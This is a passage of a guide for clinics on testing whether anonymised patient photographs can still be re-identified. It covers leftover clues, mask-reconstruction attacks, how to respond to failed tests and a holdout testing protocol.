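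Readable text is an even simpler clue. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) compared the text in photographs before and after anonymisation, with a score of 1 for identical text. On indoor scenes, two systems that alter only people scored 0.87 and 0.77, so most signs and labels survived. In the paper's own system, an AI model flags private content and describes the scene with and without it. A language model then writes instructions for an image editor, which changes the sensitive parts. This system scored between 0.21 and 0.42, depending on the instructions.

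Classifiers trained on the rewritten indoor scenes and tested on the originals were right 77.1% to 80.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% after training on the originals. The detector flagged 97.5% of private pictures when looking for any private content, but only 89.2% of those showing a disability, injury or medicine when looking for these alone. It missed about one in nine of these pictures, which is too many for a clinic to skip a manual check.

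Clothing can link photographs even when no face is visible. An example in *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests that software for matching people by their whole body relies heavily on colour. If a patient wears the same red jumper in five photographs from one visit, matching one of them may identify the rest, so the clinic should test pictures from the same visit separately from pictures taken months apart.

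Testers can measure how much the image reveals about identity outside the face by blacking out the whole face and running every recogniser again, including one retrained on blacked-out images. Any success above chance must come from clues outside the face. Cropping more closely removes many of these clues, but hair and jawline may remain.

### Reconstructing what the mask hid

Todt and colleagues distinguish two ways of undoing a mask. *Inversion* reverses the masking operation, such as by putting shuffled blocks back in order. *Reconstruction* fills in missing parts from what remains. For example, hiding only the left eye conceals very little, because the right eye usually shows its colour.

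In one study, researchers trained a network to restore altered pictures, using pairs of clear and altered pictures from 4,500 people, then applied it to altered pictures of 300 others. The attacker needed clear photographs of those 300 only to identify them afterwards, not to train the network. Across 15 methods, recognisers identified people from the restored pictures 49.2% of the time when comparing them with clear photographs and 27.1% when comparing them with altered ones. A clinic that tests restored pictures against altered ones could therefore miss almost half of the successful identifications.

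A restored face may look convincing without resembling the patient, because a generator can fill a black rectangle with a plausible nose learned from other people. Only details inferred from the visible pixels reveal anything about the patient. In *PRIVATEEDIT*, an image editor produced faces with a similarity to the originals of 0.12 when given masked photographs and 0.39 when given the whole face. This is mildly reassuring, but the editor was making professional portraits and had not been trained to restore these masks.

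Secret settings are a weak defence because an employee or a later software release might reveal them. *NullFace* reports an attempt to undo its face replacement by applying the identity change in reverse. The re-identification rate rose from 0.08% to 0.31% on one collection and from 0.11% to 0.35% on another. These rates are still low, but the attacker lacked two of the settings. Testing should assume that the attacker knows every setting except the fresh random noise, which the clinic discards after masking each picture.

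### What to do when a test fails

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The average passes, but some patients or groups exceed the limit | Tighten the budget |
| An unseen or retrained recogniser succeeds, or reversal works | Change the method |
| The task label alone identifies people too well | Coarsen the label |
| The remaining clues are necessary for the task or impossible to remove | Restrict access |
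| No version meets both the privacy limit and the minimum accuracy | Do not release |

Tightening the budget means strengthening the mask for everyone, since a stronger mask only for exposed patients would make them stand out. Tightening makes sense when stronger settings steadily reduce identification. If a retrained recogniser still identifies 61% of patients after the clinic doubles the shuffling, more shuffling won't help, and the clinic needs a method that removes information, such as hiding or redrawing the region.

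Coarsening the label helps when even a perfect mask would not protect a patient's identity. If only two patients are over 90, a correct label of "over 90" gives an attacker a 50% chance of guessing which one is in the image. Widening the label to "over 70" may solve the problem while making little difference to the laboratory.

To restrict access, the clinic can run the laboratory's training program on its own computers and give the laboratory the trained classifier instead of the photographs. Nobody can look through a classifier for clothing they recognise, but it can still leak information about its training data, so the clinic has to test it too.

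After any change to the mask, the clinic has to repeat the whole protocol. Each time it adjusts the mask in response to a result, it is using the test patients to help build the mask. With 1,000 patients, it might therefore use 400 to build the mask, 300 for repeated trials and 300 for one final test. The clinic and the laboratory should agree on a minimum accuracy before the final test, while neither knows which figure would allow the release. If the mask then fails on accuracy or privacy, the clinic does not release the photographs.
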